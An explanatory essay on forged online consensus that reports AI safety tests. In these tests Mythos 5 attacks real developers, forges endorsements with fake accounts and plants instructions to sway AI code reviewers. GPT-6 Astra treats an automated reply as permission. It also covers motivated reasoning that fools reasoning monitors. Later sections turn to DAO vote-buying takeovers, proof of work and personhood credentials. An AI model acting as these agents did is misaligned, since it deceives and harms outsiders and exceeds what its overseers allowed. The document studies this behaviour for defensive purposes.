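AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is, and Anthropic includes such filters with its generally released models. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on Fable 5, the generally available sibling of Mythos 5, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 itself, which Anthropic offers to invited organisations, lacks the filters built into Fable 5.

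The instructions for some tasks also mistakenly barred agents from the network they needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of ten runs with this mistake. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions, but some agents took unsanctioned actions even when their instructions were correct. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because AISI had not thought a model with safety training would need that instruction.

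It is harder to establish what the model believed. Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if the testers had invented them. AISI could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but this text isn't a reliable record of what caused the action.

A smaller model that summarised Mythos 5's reasoning once refused to help with plans involving social engineering. AISI first took this as a sign that Mythos 5 was reasoning deceptively. In later replays, such refusals appeared in 15 to 45 per cent of transcripts, depending on the model, so a single refusal is weak evidence about what Mythos 5 believed.

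### Replaying the attack

In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis based on replays, in which researchers can restart a model from any point in a recorded run, change something in the record, and watch what it does next. In both sets of replays, other AI models simulated the websites' responses, and nothing accessed the real internet.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at several points, with these results:

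| Starting point | Change to the record | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early in the run | Its earlier reasoning now notes that it might harm real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | None | Stopped on its own in 2% |
| During the attack | The record now shows that the developers are real | Stopped in 5% |

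Anthropic suggests that attacks build a kind of "momentum" once they start. Recognising the harm early prevented most attacks, but recognising it late prevented almost none.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI restarted the model just before it proposed its malicious change. In long runs, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, including that the maintainers were real people and that the maintainers were outside the scope of the exercise.

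With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues count preparing an attack as continuing it, so these figures include replays in which the model prepared another attack but did not attempt it.

The two analyses agree more than you would expect from the 13 per cent and the 25 out of 25. AISI's replays began after the model had posted a deceptive message on the project's page, so they resemble Anthropic's replays from the middle of the attack. In both analyses, evidence that the victims were real had little effect. A direct order worked much better, although it failed three times.

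### Bad reasons that all point one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 instead of letting it continue. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. When left to continue from the same summary, it attacked anyway. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often showed the same gap between answers and actions, although for three of them it mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

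When Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, it usually gave poor reasons. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and counted how often each appeared:

- In 90 per cent of answers, the model cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it took as a sign that the maintainer was not a person. Many human programmers keep such a file.
- In 49 per cent, it found it suspicious that the maintainer invited contributions, as open-source developers commonly do.
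- In 17 per cent, it argued that a proper test would never permit an attack on a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the test. This assumes the attack was part of the test in the first place.

Every one of these errors supported the conclusion that let the model continue, whereas careless reasoning would sometimes have erred the other way. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated, although by another model's assessment, its new observations in 18 of 25 replays suggested the maintainer was real.

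Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish a task. They say their evidence for this explanation is indirect because they don't have the details of Anthropic's training.

If they are right, forged support by AI agents will be harder to catch by monitoring the agents' reasoning, because the reasoning will contain an argument that the deception is harmless. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a different incident for this reason.

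### Are newer models better behaved?

In Anthropic's replays, newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. AISI ran a broader test with 100 invented scenarios. In each one, a model took over a difficult hacking challenge after earlier attempts had failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

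| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

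Anthropic's models became less likely to attack after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's became more likely with each release from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly refrained when the attack looked difficult. Opus 4.8 might have scored higher in a longer test, since most of its runs hit a length limit.

Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement in its models. AISI replies that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, and may have been careful for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs. An improvement due to training should carry over to ordinary use, but one due to suspicion could disappear whenever a model believes it isn't being tested.

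A model can also look worse because it suspects its environment is fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, so it may have treated the exercise as a game. Järviniemi and colleagues still count its attacks as failures, because the models in the real incidents also wrongly claimed that their targets were simulated.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent tried to pressure a software maintainer outside any test. The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer who helps run matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the code to take part in every contribution. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, proposed a change, and Shambaugh closed the request.

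The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI and fear of competition. In a second post, it advised readers to "Fight back". It later apologised, and kept proposing changes to other projects. Shambaugh described the attack as ineffectual but thought it would work on the right person. He also worried that an AI system screening job applicants might one day find the post and treat it as evidence against him.

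The agent forged no support. It used one identity, openly presented itself as an AI, and tried to create bad consequences for the person who had refused. Mythos 5, by contrast, invented other people who disagreed with the refusal.

It is much less certain that MJ Rathbun acted on its own initiative. Shambaugh associates it with OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it running on their own computer. He thought it more than likely that nobody had told the agent to attack him, but when he wrote that, he didn't know who ran it, which model it used or what its instructions were. The owner could have requested the post or given the agent a combative personality that made such a post likely. AISI, by contrast, had the full instructions and could see that they never asked for deception.

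### Why agreement on Moltbook was weak evidence

OpenClaw agents also had their own social network, Moltbook, which opened in January 2026. *Who Gets to Be Real Online?* (King, 2026) reports that 32,000 AI accounts joined within days, debated consciousness and formed communities, and that the press covered them like a new civilisation. King says it then emerged that a handful of people had produced most of what looked like a culture of machines. King, who runs a marketing company, gives no figures for this, but the claim is plausible because joining was easy. According to Shambaugh, a newcomer needed only an unverified account on X.

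A post on Moltbook could have been written by a person, by an agent that a person had told what to write, or by an agent without specific instructions. Only the last would show what AI agents do on their own initiative, and a reader couldn't tell the three apart.

The number of agents that agree doesn't show how much independent support a view has. Security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. If one person's 88 agents have similar instructions, and the views of any two have a correlation of 0.5, then statistically they count as only 88 / (1 + 87 × 0.5), or about two, independent views. Agents with different owners may also run on the same model, and their agreement then partly reflects that model's habits.

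AI agents can reach agreement without being told to, as in Ashery and colleagues' naming game, but that was a controlled experiment and the researchers wrote every prompt. On Moltbook, agreement among agents mostly reflected what their owners had set up.

### Approval as an obstacle

An agent that has to complete a task can treat a person's refusal as an obstacle to work around. In a separate test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software where no reviewer has to approve an upload. The GitHub project did have a reviewer, and the model resorted to forging endorsements. Anthropic considered the GitHub case more dishonest.

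Faking an endorsement is an easier way to get malicious code past a reviewer than disguising the code well enough to survive careful inspection, because it takes only one more account and a few sentences. A person who tried this would also risk their reputation and possibly prosecution, but neither risk deters an agent unless its training or its operator supplies a substitute. AISI reports that when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent considered switching to a new identity. This tactic, called whitewashing, is possible when pseudonyms are easy to create.

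*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in AISI's simulations. GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It sometimes made harmless contributions before a malicious one, as a dishonest seller might earn good ratings before cheating.

GPT-6 Astra also assumed it had approval that nobody had given. In the ten scenarios that most often provoked misbehaviour, it asked its operator for permission in 82 per cent of runs, and the only reply was an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. In the same scenarios, adding a line saying that anything not listed was out of scope reduced attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

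Replacing the human reviewer with an AI would not remove the problem. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the other eight Mythos 5 runs, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to influence its verdict.

The GitHub attack failed because somebody ran the code, after which the number of accounts praising the change made no difference. People reading a product review or voting in an online poll usually have no such test and rely heavily on the apparent support of others. Even with code, AISI warns that in several cases the attack was only narrowly stopped, by alert people rather than a technical barrier.

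### How often this has happened

AISI and Anthropic describe forged endorsements on the live internet in only one run, which was one of Mythos 5's 43. Even if the runs had been independent, one case in 43 would be compatible with a true rate from under 0.1 per cent to about 12 per cent. The runs were not independent, because the agents shared accounts. Any rate estimated from them would also apply only to this kind of test.

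Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search for serious incidents, covering about 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other sources. It found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and nothing else as severe. The assessment excluded AISI's incident. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases, so a search that finds nothing doesn't guarantee that nothing happened. The transcripts Anthropic lists come mainly from its own work, so the scan is weak evidence about what customers' agents do.

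In simulations, some models attack outsiders frequently and others rarely, and the attacks often include fake identities. Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 27 per cent of its runs and then tried to influence a human reviewer in 6 per cent.

In August 2026, AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But outsiders would struggle to recognise a case. A platform that uncovers a sock puppet can see what the account posted but not the agent's instructions, so only whoever holds the agent's logs can tell whether a person asked for the deception.

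## Would a cost in energy or money protect online consensus?

Mythos 5 could invent a supporter on GitHub almost for free. One proposed defence is to make participants spend something that software can't copy, such as electricity or money, each time they take part. Bitcoin works this way and has a long record to examine.

### Why extra names gain nothing under proof of work

Bitcoin's ledger is a chain of blocks, each holding about 1,000 to 2,000 payments. "Miners" are computers that compete to add the next block. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, describes the contest:

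1. A miner gathers pending payments and checks that each sender signed the payment and has the money, and that no two payments spend the same coins.
2. It adds a reference to the previous block and a random string of characters, then runs everything through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number of fixed length.
3. If the number starts with enough zeros, the miner has won. Otherwise it changes the random string and tries again.
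4. The winner sends out the block. Other miners can check it almost instantly, and they move on to the next one.
5. If two versions of the chain exist, miners treat the one that took more computation as the official record.

The hash of a block from January 2024 began with 19 zeros, which happens in about one of every 75 billion trillion attempts. The only known way to win often is to make a huge number of attempts.

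Suppose all miners together make 1,000 attempts a second, and one operator makes 100 of them. The operator has a 10 per cent chance of adding the next block. If the operator splits the same machines among 10,000 names, each name has a 0.001 per cent chance, and the operator's total chance is still 10 per cent. In the online poll of 600 against 400, by contrast, 201 extra names added 201 votes.

A miner's weight isn't always proportional to its computation. Budish cites research showing that a large miner can sometimes earn more than its share by holding back a solved block and privately starting on the next one. But this advantage comes from the miner's size, and using extra names doesn't increase it.

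### Proof of stake has a cost but no physical anchor

In proof of stake, participants deposit coins and vote on which version of the chain is correct, with each vote weighted by the size of the deposit. Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency network, switched to this method in 2022. If participants have deposited 10 million coins in total, someone with 1 million of them has a tenth of the voting weight, whether the coins are in one account or split across ten thousand.

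The main cost, as Ford notes, is the lost use of the money. If a million dollars could earn 4 per cent elsewhere, locking it up costs $40,000 a year. Some protocols also confiscate the stake of participants who cheat, a penalty called slashing. The method uses far less electricity than Bitcoin mining, which by the estimates Budish cites consumes 0.3 to 0.8 per cent of the world's supply.

A stake is only an entry in the ledger it helps to protect, so a protocol can destroy a cheat's stake, which it can't do to a mining machine. But someone who controls the ledger also controls the punishment. Budish and two colleagues proved that a protocol like Ethereum's can punish an attacker without harming honest participants, but only if the attacker holds less than two thirds of the stake and the network delivers messages reliably. Other researchers proved that no protocol can guarantee that it will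 destroy a large enough attacker's stake before the attacker withdraws it.

### The claim that only energy is safe

Some supporters of Bitcoin make a much stronger claim, which is that only energy can secure anything online. Its fullest statement is the MIT thesis of a US Space Force officer, Lowery (2023), in *Softwar*, which treats proof of work as a way for countries to impose physical costs on one another through computer networks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

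- Software is a set of rules, so the people who write the rules, or find flaws in them, control what it does.
- Adding more rules doesn't help, because those rules are also software.
- Proof of work makes an attacker spend real energy, which no flaw in the rules can provide for free.
- Bitcoin shows that this works, because it ran for thirteen years without anyone hacking its ledger.
- The same method could therefore protect any kind of information, and could reduce spam, bots, troll farms and Sybil attacks.

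The argument applies to AI only if we also assume that an AI system may get around any rule but needs as much energy as anyone else to produce a proof of work.

That last premise is mostly right, as long as nobody finds a shortcut through the hash function. AI has made comments far cheaper to write, but it can't get more hashes out of the same electricity. Better chips can, but engineers were already improving those without AI.

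The other premises are weaker. Lopp (2023), in *Softwar Thesis Review*, supports Bitcoin but rejects most of the thesis. He points out that software checks the proof of work. The network's computers also run code to enforce the other rules of a valid block, such as the requirement that senders own the money they send, and burning electricity doesn't make the code correct. Someone exploited a flaw in Bitcoin's protocol in 2010, and developers have since fixed similarly serious flaws before anyone used them. An AI good at finding flaws in code would be dangerous to Bitcoin for the same reason it is dangerous to any other program.

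Lopp also objects that Bitcoin's method can't secure large volumes of data. The ledger records about 288,000 payments a day, at 2,000 payments a block and a block every ten minutes. Recording all 22 million comments on the 2017 net neutrality proposal, at one payment per comment, would have taken 76 days and left no room for anything else.

Lowery also warns that 51 colluding members of a 100-seat senate could seize control of a country. Lopp points out that Lowery never discusses the matching weakness in proof of work, where anyone who controls a majority of the computing power can rewrite recent records.

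Some systems resist fake accounts without spending energy on mining. For example, a poll can invite randomly chosen homes, and an election can use a register and polling stations.

### The running cost of security

Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, asks how much a network has to spend to make a majority attack unprofitable. In the classic attack, the attacker pays a seller in bitcoin, receives the goods, and then releases a longer chain that leaves out the payment, keeping both the goods and the coins.

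Let *R* be what miners earn for each block. Anyone can start mining, so people add machines until the cost of mining a block is about *R*. To outpace the honest miners, an attacker has to match their spending for as long as the attack takes. If it takes *t* blocks, it costs about *t × R*. If the attack would gain *V*, it loses money only when

*t × R > V*

or, in other words, when *R* is greater than *V / t*.

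In recent years, miners earned an average of about $250,000 a block, or $36 million a day. An attack that takes 12 blocks, or two hours, would cost about $3 million, so spending $36 million every day deters only attacks worth less than that. To deter a billion-dollar attack, the network would have to pay miners $83 million a block, or $4.4 trillion a year. Budish calculates that in some scenarios the cost would exceed the output of the world economy.

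An attack may cost even less than this, because the attacker also earns the block rewards on the new chain. Budish finds that the net cost is zero under idealised conditions.

He argues that nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin this way because its mining machines are useless for anything else. An attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would make the attacker's machines nearly worthless. The attacker would then lose the price of the machines as well as two hours of running costs, which makes the attack 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive. But this defence works only if the currency could collapse, and someone who has bet on a collapse would welcome one.

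The Becker Friedman Institute's (2022) summary of the argument lists developments that could make an attack cheap again. A glut of mining chips would let attackers get machines cheaply. A fall in mining rewards could leave more than half of the machines idle, and their owners would lose little by renting them out for an attack. Bitcoin could also become more useful without paying miners more, which would raise the gain from an attack but not its cost.

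Banks face this problem on a smaller scale. A robber has to get past the guards and also risks being caught by the police and sent to prison. One police force can protect many banks, because robbers don't attack them all at once. If banks relied on the equivalent of proof of work, each one would need enough guards at all times to defeat any gang without help from the police.

The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary vote. Suppose a website requires a proof of work for each vote in a poll that stands at 600 to 400, and an attacker would gain $1,000 by reversing the result. The attacker needs 201 extra votes, so each vote has to cost about $5 to make the attack unprofitable. The 1,000 honest voters would together spend about $5,000 to stop a $1,000 fraud. If the poll stood at 50,100 to 49,900, the attacker would still need 201 votes and each vote would still have to cost about $5, but the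 100,000 honest voters would spend about $500,000.

### What energy doesn't secure

Proof of work protects the order of records but not their truth. Miners check signatures and balances using only the ledger. If someone records the claim that a blender is excellent or that a candidate won an election, miners can confirm who signed the claim and when it entered the ledger, but not whether it is true.

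A cost in energy or money also doesn't give each person an equal say, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to measure what people think. A company with $1 million to spend can outvote 1,000 people with $100 each, even if it uses only one name.

The rule also favours whoever owns the most suitable computers. For Bitcoin, these are specialised mining machines, and ordinary data centres are poor substitutes. But a puzzle meant for the public has to run on phones and laptops, so it would also run on the general-purpose chips in large data centres. The companies with the most of these chips include those that build AI.

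### Buying a vote: the BonkDAO takeover

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that keeps a common fund on a blockchain and decides how to spend it by voting with tokens. Extra accounts don't give anyone more votes, but an attacker can buy more tokens.

BonkDAO managed a fund for BONK, a dog-themed joke currency. On 30 June 2026, someone submitted a proposal to adopt a new system of governance. It also included an instruction to send about 4.4 trillion BONK from the fund to an outside account. According to Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M*, the transfer was poorly disguised, since it was one of only two actions the proposal listed.

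A proposal needed the approval of 1 per cent of all BONK in existence to pass. Hypernative (2026), a security company, reports that the attacker bought 882 billion BONK, or 1.003 per cent, for about $4.09 million. Halborn (2026) puts the cost at $4.4 million, and the analysis firm Chainalysis counted $8 million worth of tokens, some of them borrowed.

BTC-Echo's *Angreifer raubt BonkDAO mit einem einzigen Vote aus* reports that only seven accounts voted on the BonkDAO proposal, while more than 18,000 members did not. The proposal passed on 6 July with 99.9 per cent in favour, and $21.2 million left the fund. Rekt's *BonkDAO* stresses that nothing malfunctioned, because the software counted the votes and carried out the result as designed.

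The votes probably cost the attacker well below $4 million, because a voter still owns the tokens after the vote. The price of BONK fell by more than 10 per cent after the takeover. If the attacker could sell everything at a 10 per cent loss, the votes cost about $400,000, or 2 per cent of the proceeds. A large sale would push the price down further, but the attacker didn't need to sell at once. Maleki and colleagues describe this problem, in which influence comes from an asset that the owner can keep and reuse.

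Similar takeovers followed the same pattern:

- In June 2026, an attacker bought a majority of the votes in a project called Token of Power and took about $1.58 million. Bitcoinist's *Token Of Power Governance Exploit Drains $1.58 Million In WETH, TRM Says* explains that the rules had no waiting period, so the attacker could propose, approve and carry out the change within a single block.
- In August, an attacker reportedly spent only $951 on tokens that gave control of votes at Term Labs, a lending project, and took $8.5 million. The figures come from Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), a brief summary of another outlet's story, so they are less certain than those for BonkDAO.
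- In October, a vote gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance, and about $1 million moved out, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026).

A waiting period between a vote and its execution gives members time to react, but it helps only if somebody is watching. BonkDAO's proposal, for example, was open to inspection for almost a week. Raising the approval threshold makes an attack more expensive, but it may also stop honest proposals from passing because so few members vote.

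### What AI could add to token votes

The BonkDAO attacker needed money and inattentive members, but not AI. AI could make such attacks easier in several ways, though none of these happened in the 2026 takeovers.

An AI agent could search for funds to attack. An attack may be profitable whenever the votes needed to empty a fund cost less than the fund holds. The price of the voting token, the approval threshold and the size of the fund are often public, so an agent could check thousands of funds a day.

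AI could also arrange bribes. An attacker could pay token owners for their votes instead of buying tokens. Negotiating with thousands of small holders used to take too much work, but at the price of AI writing given earlier, a message to each of BonkDAO's 18,000 inactive members would cost about $27. The attacker could use the public ledger to check that each holder voted as agreed, which would be much harder with a secret ballot.

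An AI that can find flaws in code might be able to take a DAO's money without winning a vote. DAOs keep their money in programs that carry out decisions automatically, and a flaw in such a program could release the money.

But AI could also help defenders. BonkDAO was vulnerable because thousands of people had no time or interest to read a proposal. A holder could ask an agent to read every proposal and vote against any that sends the fund's money to an unknown account. Even a simple program might have caught the BonkDAO proposal. The danger is that many holders would use the same few models. One well-chosen sentence can sway most copies of a model, as has happened with shopping agents, and a proposal's author could test the wording on the same model beforehand.

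### Prediction markets and the problem of truth

On a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price of a bet serves as a collective estimate of its probability. Afterwards, somebody has to decide what happened. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, leaves disputed cases to the holders of a token called UMA.

Under UMA's rules, a proposed answer stands unless somebody challenges it in time. If challenges continue, token holders vote, with votes weighted by the tokens they hold. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026) describes a bet, with more than $60 million in trading, on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May, but announced the sale only on 1 June.

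People who had bet on "yes" argued that the sale happened before the deadline. Polymarket replied that the sale hadn't been confirmed by then. The price of "yes" fell below one cent during the vote, although nobody disputed that the company had sold the coins. The ledger was reliable evidence of who had placed which bet, but it couldn't be used to decide which reading of the question was right.

The people who vote may also have money on the result. A Wall Street Journal analysis, republished in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had a stake in the bet they were judging in more than 300 disputes over a year, or nearly one in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. According to Crypto Valley Journal, one participant used 25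 per cent of the voting power in the questionable settlement of a $7 million contract in March 2025.

Polymarket told the newspaper that only 0.2 per cent of its contracts go to a vote, and a spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. A voter with a stake in the outcome can still be right. But the incentives are poor even for voters with no such stake, because UMA fines people who vote with the minority. The fine is meant to encourage correct answers, but if ten wallets usually decide the result, a small holder avoids it by guessing how those ten will vote, which may not be the same as finding out what happened. A large majority is then weak evidence that many people independently reached the same answer.

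### Putting a small price on each post

Most online consensus systems don't manage money and don't need a blockchain, but they could still charge a small price for each account, post or vote. In the blog essay *We are going to need proof of work for everything*, Sam calls for a replacement for the effort that used to make a document or photograph credible, but doubts that energy-intensive mining would work for social interaction.

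The simplest form of the idea is a computational stamp, such as hashcash. The sender's computer has to solve a small puzzle like Bitcoin's before an email or a comment goes out, and the recipient's computer can check the answer instantly. The delay is hardly noticeable to someone writing to a few friends, but sending a million messages requires solving a million puzzles.

Lopp put such a puzzle on his website's contact form and still receives some unwanted messages, but far fewer than before. He also warns that visitors may wait tens of seconds or even minutes, because the time needed to find an answer is random. If a puzzle takes 20 seconds on average, about one in 20 attempts will take longer than a minute.

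Suppose a forum requires a stamp that takes 20 seconds to compute for each post, and each member writes ten posts a day. Suppose also that an ordinary computer draws 100 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An operator with 10,000 accounts must make 100,000 stamps a day, which takes 2 million seconds of computing, or 24 computers running around the clock. The table compares the stamps with a refundable deposit of $10 per account, at an interest rate of 4 per cent, and with a subscription of $1 a month.

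| Price of taking part | Honest user with one account | Operator with 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 20-second stamp on each post | Over three minutes of computing a day, and 30 cents of electricity a year | 24 computers, and about $3,000 of electricity a year |
| $10 refundable deposit | 40 cents a year in lost interest | $4,000 a year in lost interest, plus $10 for each account the forum catches |
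| $1 monthly subscription | $12 a year | $120,000 a year |

Writing the 100,000 posts with AI would cost the operator about $150 a day at the price given earlier, and the electricity for the stamps would add only about $8. A stamp that cost the operator even one cent in electricity would take an ordinary computer 40 minutes to compute, and few honest users would wait that long to post a comment.

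The stamp is also least fair to people with old devices. On a phone ten times slower than the computer in this example, ten posts a day would take more than half an hour of computing. An operator can buy chips built for the puzzle. If they are 1,000 times more efficient, the electricity for 100,000 posts a day costs less than a cent. Someone who has broken into other people's computers can make them solve the puzzles without paying for the power.

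A deposit works better the more accurately the forum identifies false accounts. If the forum catches half of the operator's accounts in a year, the operator loses $50,000 of the $100,000 deposited. If it catches none, the operator gets the whole $100,000 back, just as the BonkDAO attacker could sell the tokens after the vote. An honest user loses their deposit only if the forum wrongly accuses them.

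A subscription doesn't depend on detection, and the operator has to pay it again every month. Owning mining machines or tokens doesn't impose this kind of recurring cost. But every other member has to pay the subscription too. A forum with a million members would collect $12 million a year from them in order to charge the operator $120,000. Unlike the electricity used in proof of work, the $12 million isn't wasted, because it can pay for running the forum.

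A price deters an operator only if it exceeds what the accounts are worth to them. At a dollar a month each, 10,000 accounts cost $120,000 a year. A seller of cheap phone cases probably wouldn't pay that, but a government trying to influence a foreign election easily could. Friedman and Resnick's objection to entry fees applies too, since a dollar a month means more to a poor user than to a rich one. Some of the poorest members would leave, and the forum's collective verdicts would represent them less well.

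A modest fee can make most attacks unprofitable on a site with many small, low-value targets. A poll that could change a government or a share price would need a fee so high that most people would refuse to pay it.

### Could AI break the cryptography underneath?

On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each company had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while testing models it had not released. The problem lies in the mathematics itself, but the companies say the public faces no immediate danger.

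The companies are keeping their methods secret and have restricted access to the findings. They plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027 to "post-quantum" cryptography, newer standards that use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

Neither company has named the affected algorithms. techAU's *Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in internet crypto* points out that nothing in the statement shows that Bitcoin's signatures are among them. The cryptographers Adam Back and Nadim Kobeissi cautioned that nobody has demonstrated a break, according to The Block's *Elon Musk says Bitcoin is safe 'for now' as cryptography concerns spread* (2026). Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said the researchers should have published their results openly.

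If the weaknesses did extend to those signatures, proof of work wouldn't help. *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) explains that Bitcoin uses one kind of mathematics to sign payments and another, the hash function SHA-256, for mining. A thief who worked out other people's signing keys could spend their coins. Miners would accept the forged payments because the signatures would pass every check, and the energy they used would then protect the record of the theft. A similar break in other networks could let a thief vote with other people's tokens or take over their stakes. About 6.26 million bitcoin, or 31 per cent of the supply, would be exposed first because their public keys are already visible.

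Someone with a shortcut through SHA-256 could win blocks without using as much energy as other miners, which would remove the physical cost that the argument for energy depends on. Nobody has reported such a shortcut.

Bad news can also weaken proof of work without any break, because miners are paid in bitcoin. On 3 December, the price fell below $53,000, down 10 per cent in 24 hours. At that price, the 3.125 new coins in each block are worth about $166,000. By Budish's reasoning, a 12-block attack would cost about $2 million, leaving out the fees that miners also collect.

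Nine well-known Bitcoin developers have made post-quantum signatures their top priority and plan to draft proposals by the end of January 2027. Even after an upgrade, owners would have to move their coins to new addresses, and people who have lost their keys can't do that.

The discoveries change very little for likes, star ratings and open polls, because an operator who can buy accounts for ten cents each has no reason to forge a signature. Systems that check digital credentials are more exposed, because an attacker who could forge the issuer's signature could create as many valid credentials as they liked.

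## Would proof that each account belongs to a person solve the problem?

A rich operator can buy thousands of accounts on a forum that charges for them, but can't get a second account with money alone if the forum limits each person to one. To enforce that limit, the forum needs a way to tell people apart, and it usually does this by asking for names and documents, which ends anonymity.

A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. The issuer, such as a government or a company, must give each person at most one credential and take steps against theft and transfer. It must also be impossible to trace what the holder does with the credential, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

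The idea depends on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography. Adler and colleagues think it can do neither, but the claim about cryptography became less certain in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in some of it. A new credential system would be safer if it used the post-quantum standards from the start.

### From enrolment to an account

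Suppose Maya wants to join a forum that accepts personhood credentials. Adler and colleagues sketch one way the system could work:

1. Maya shows the issuer evidence that she is a person who hasn't enrolled before, such as a passport.
2. Her phone creates a private key, which stays on the phone, and a matching public key, which the issuer adds to its list of valid keys. The issuer notes that someone has used this passport to enrol.
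3. When she joins the forum, her phone combines her private key with the forum's name to compute a number called a nullifier.
4. The phone sends the forum the nullifier and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Here the statement is that the nullifier comes from a private key that matches some public key on the issuer's list.
5. The forum checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its records. If it's new, Maya gets an account.

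The same key and forum always give the same nullifier, so it works as a stable pseudonym. Maya can't open a second account by applying again, and if the forum bans her, she can't return under a new name. Her key gives an unrelated nullifier on any other site, so comparing two sites' records doesn't reveal that they share a user.

A small example shows how someone can prove that they know a secret without revealing it. Suppose all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Maya's private key is 6, and her public key is 8, the remainder of 5⁶.

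- Maya picks a random number, 3, and sends the forum 5³, which leaves 10.
- The forum replies with a random challenge, 2.
- Maya sends back 3 + 2 × 6 = 15.
- The forum checks that 5¹⁵ equals 10 × 8². Both leave 19, so it accepts the proof.

The forum sees the 15 but not the random 3 used to compute it, so it can't work out the 6. An impostor could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but wouldn't know which challenge was coming. Real systems use enormous numbers, because anyone could find a key this small by trial and error. They also extend the method to the whole list, so the forum learns that Maya's key is on it but not which key is hers.

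This privacy causes a problem when Maya loses her phone. If the issuer has kept no record connecting her to her key, it doesn't know which key to cancel. If it issues another, she has two. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry dates as a partial remedy. If credentials expire after a month, someone who falsely reports a loss has two for at most a month.

### Four ways to check that an applicant is new

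*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging these systems by how much an attacker has to pay for each additional identity. Ideally, a person's first identity would be free and any others would be impossible to get.

| Physical anchor | Who is left out | Who must be trusted | What an extra identity takes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | People far from a scanner, or in countries that have stopped the scans | The company behind the scanners | Another person's eyes, or a doctored scanner | Over 18 million people enrolled with World |
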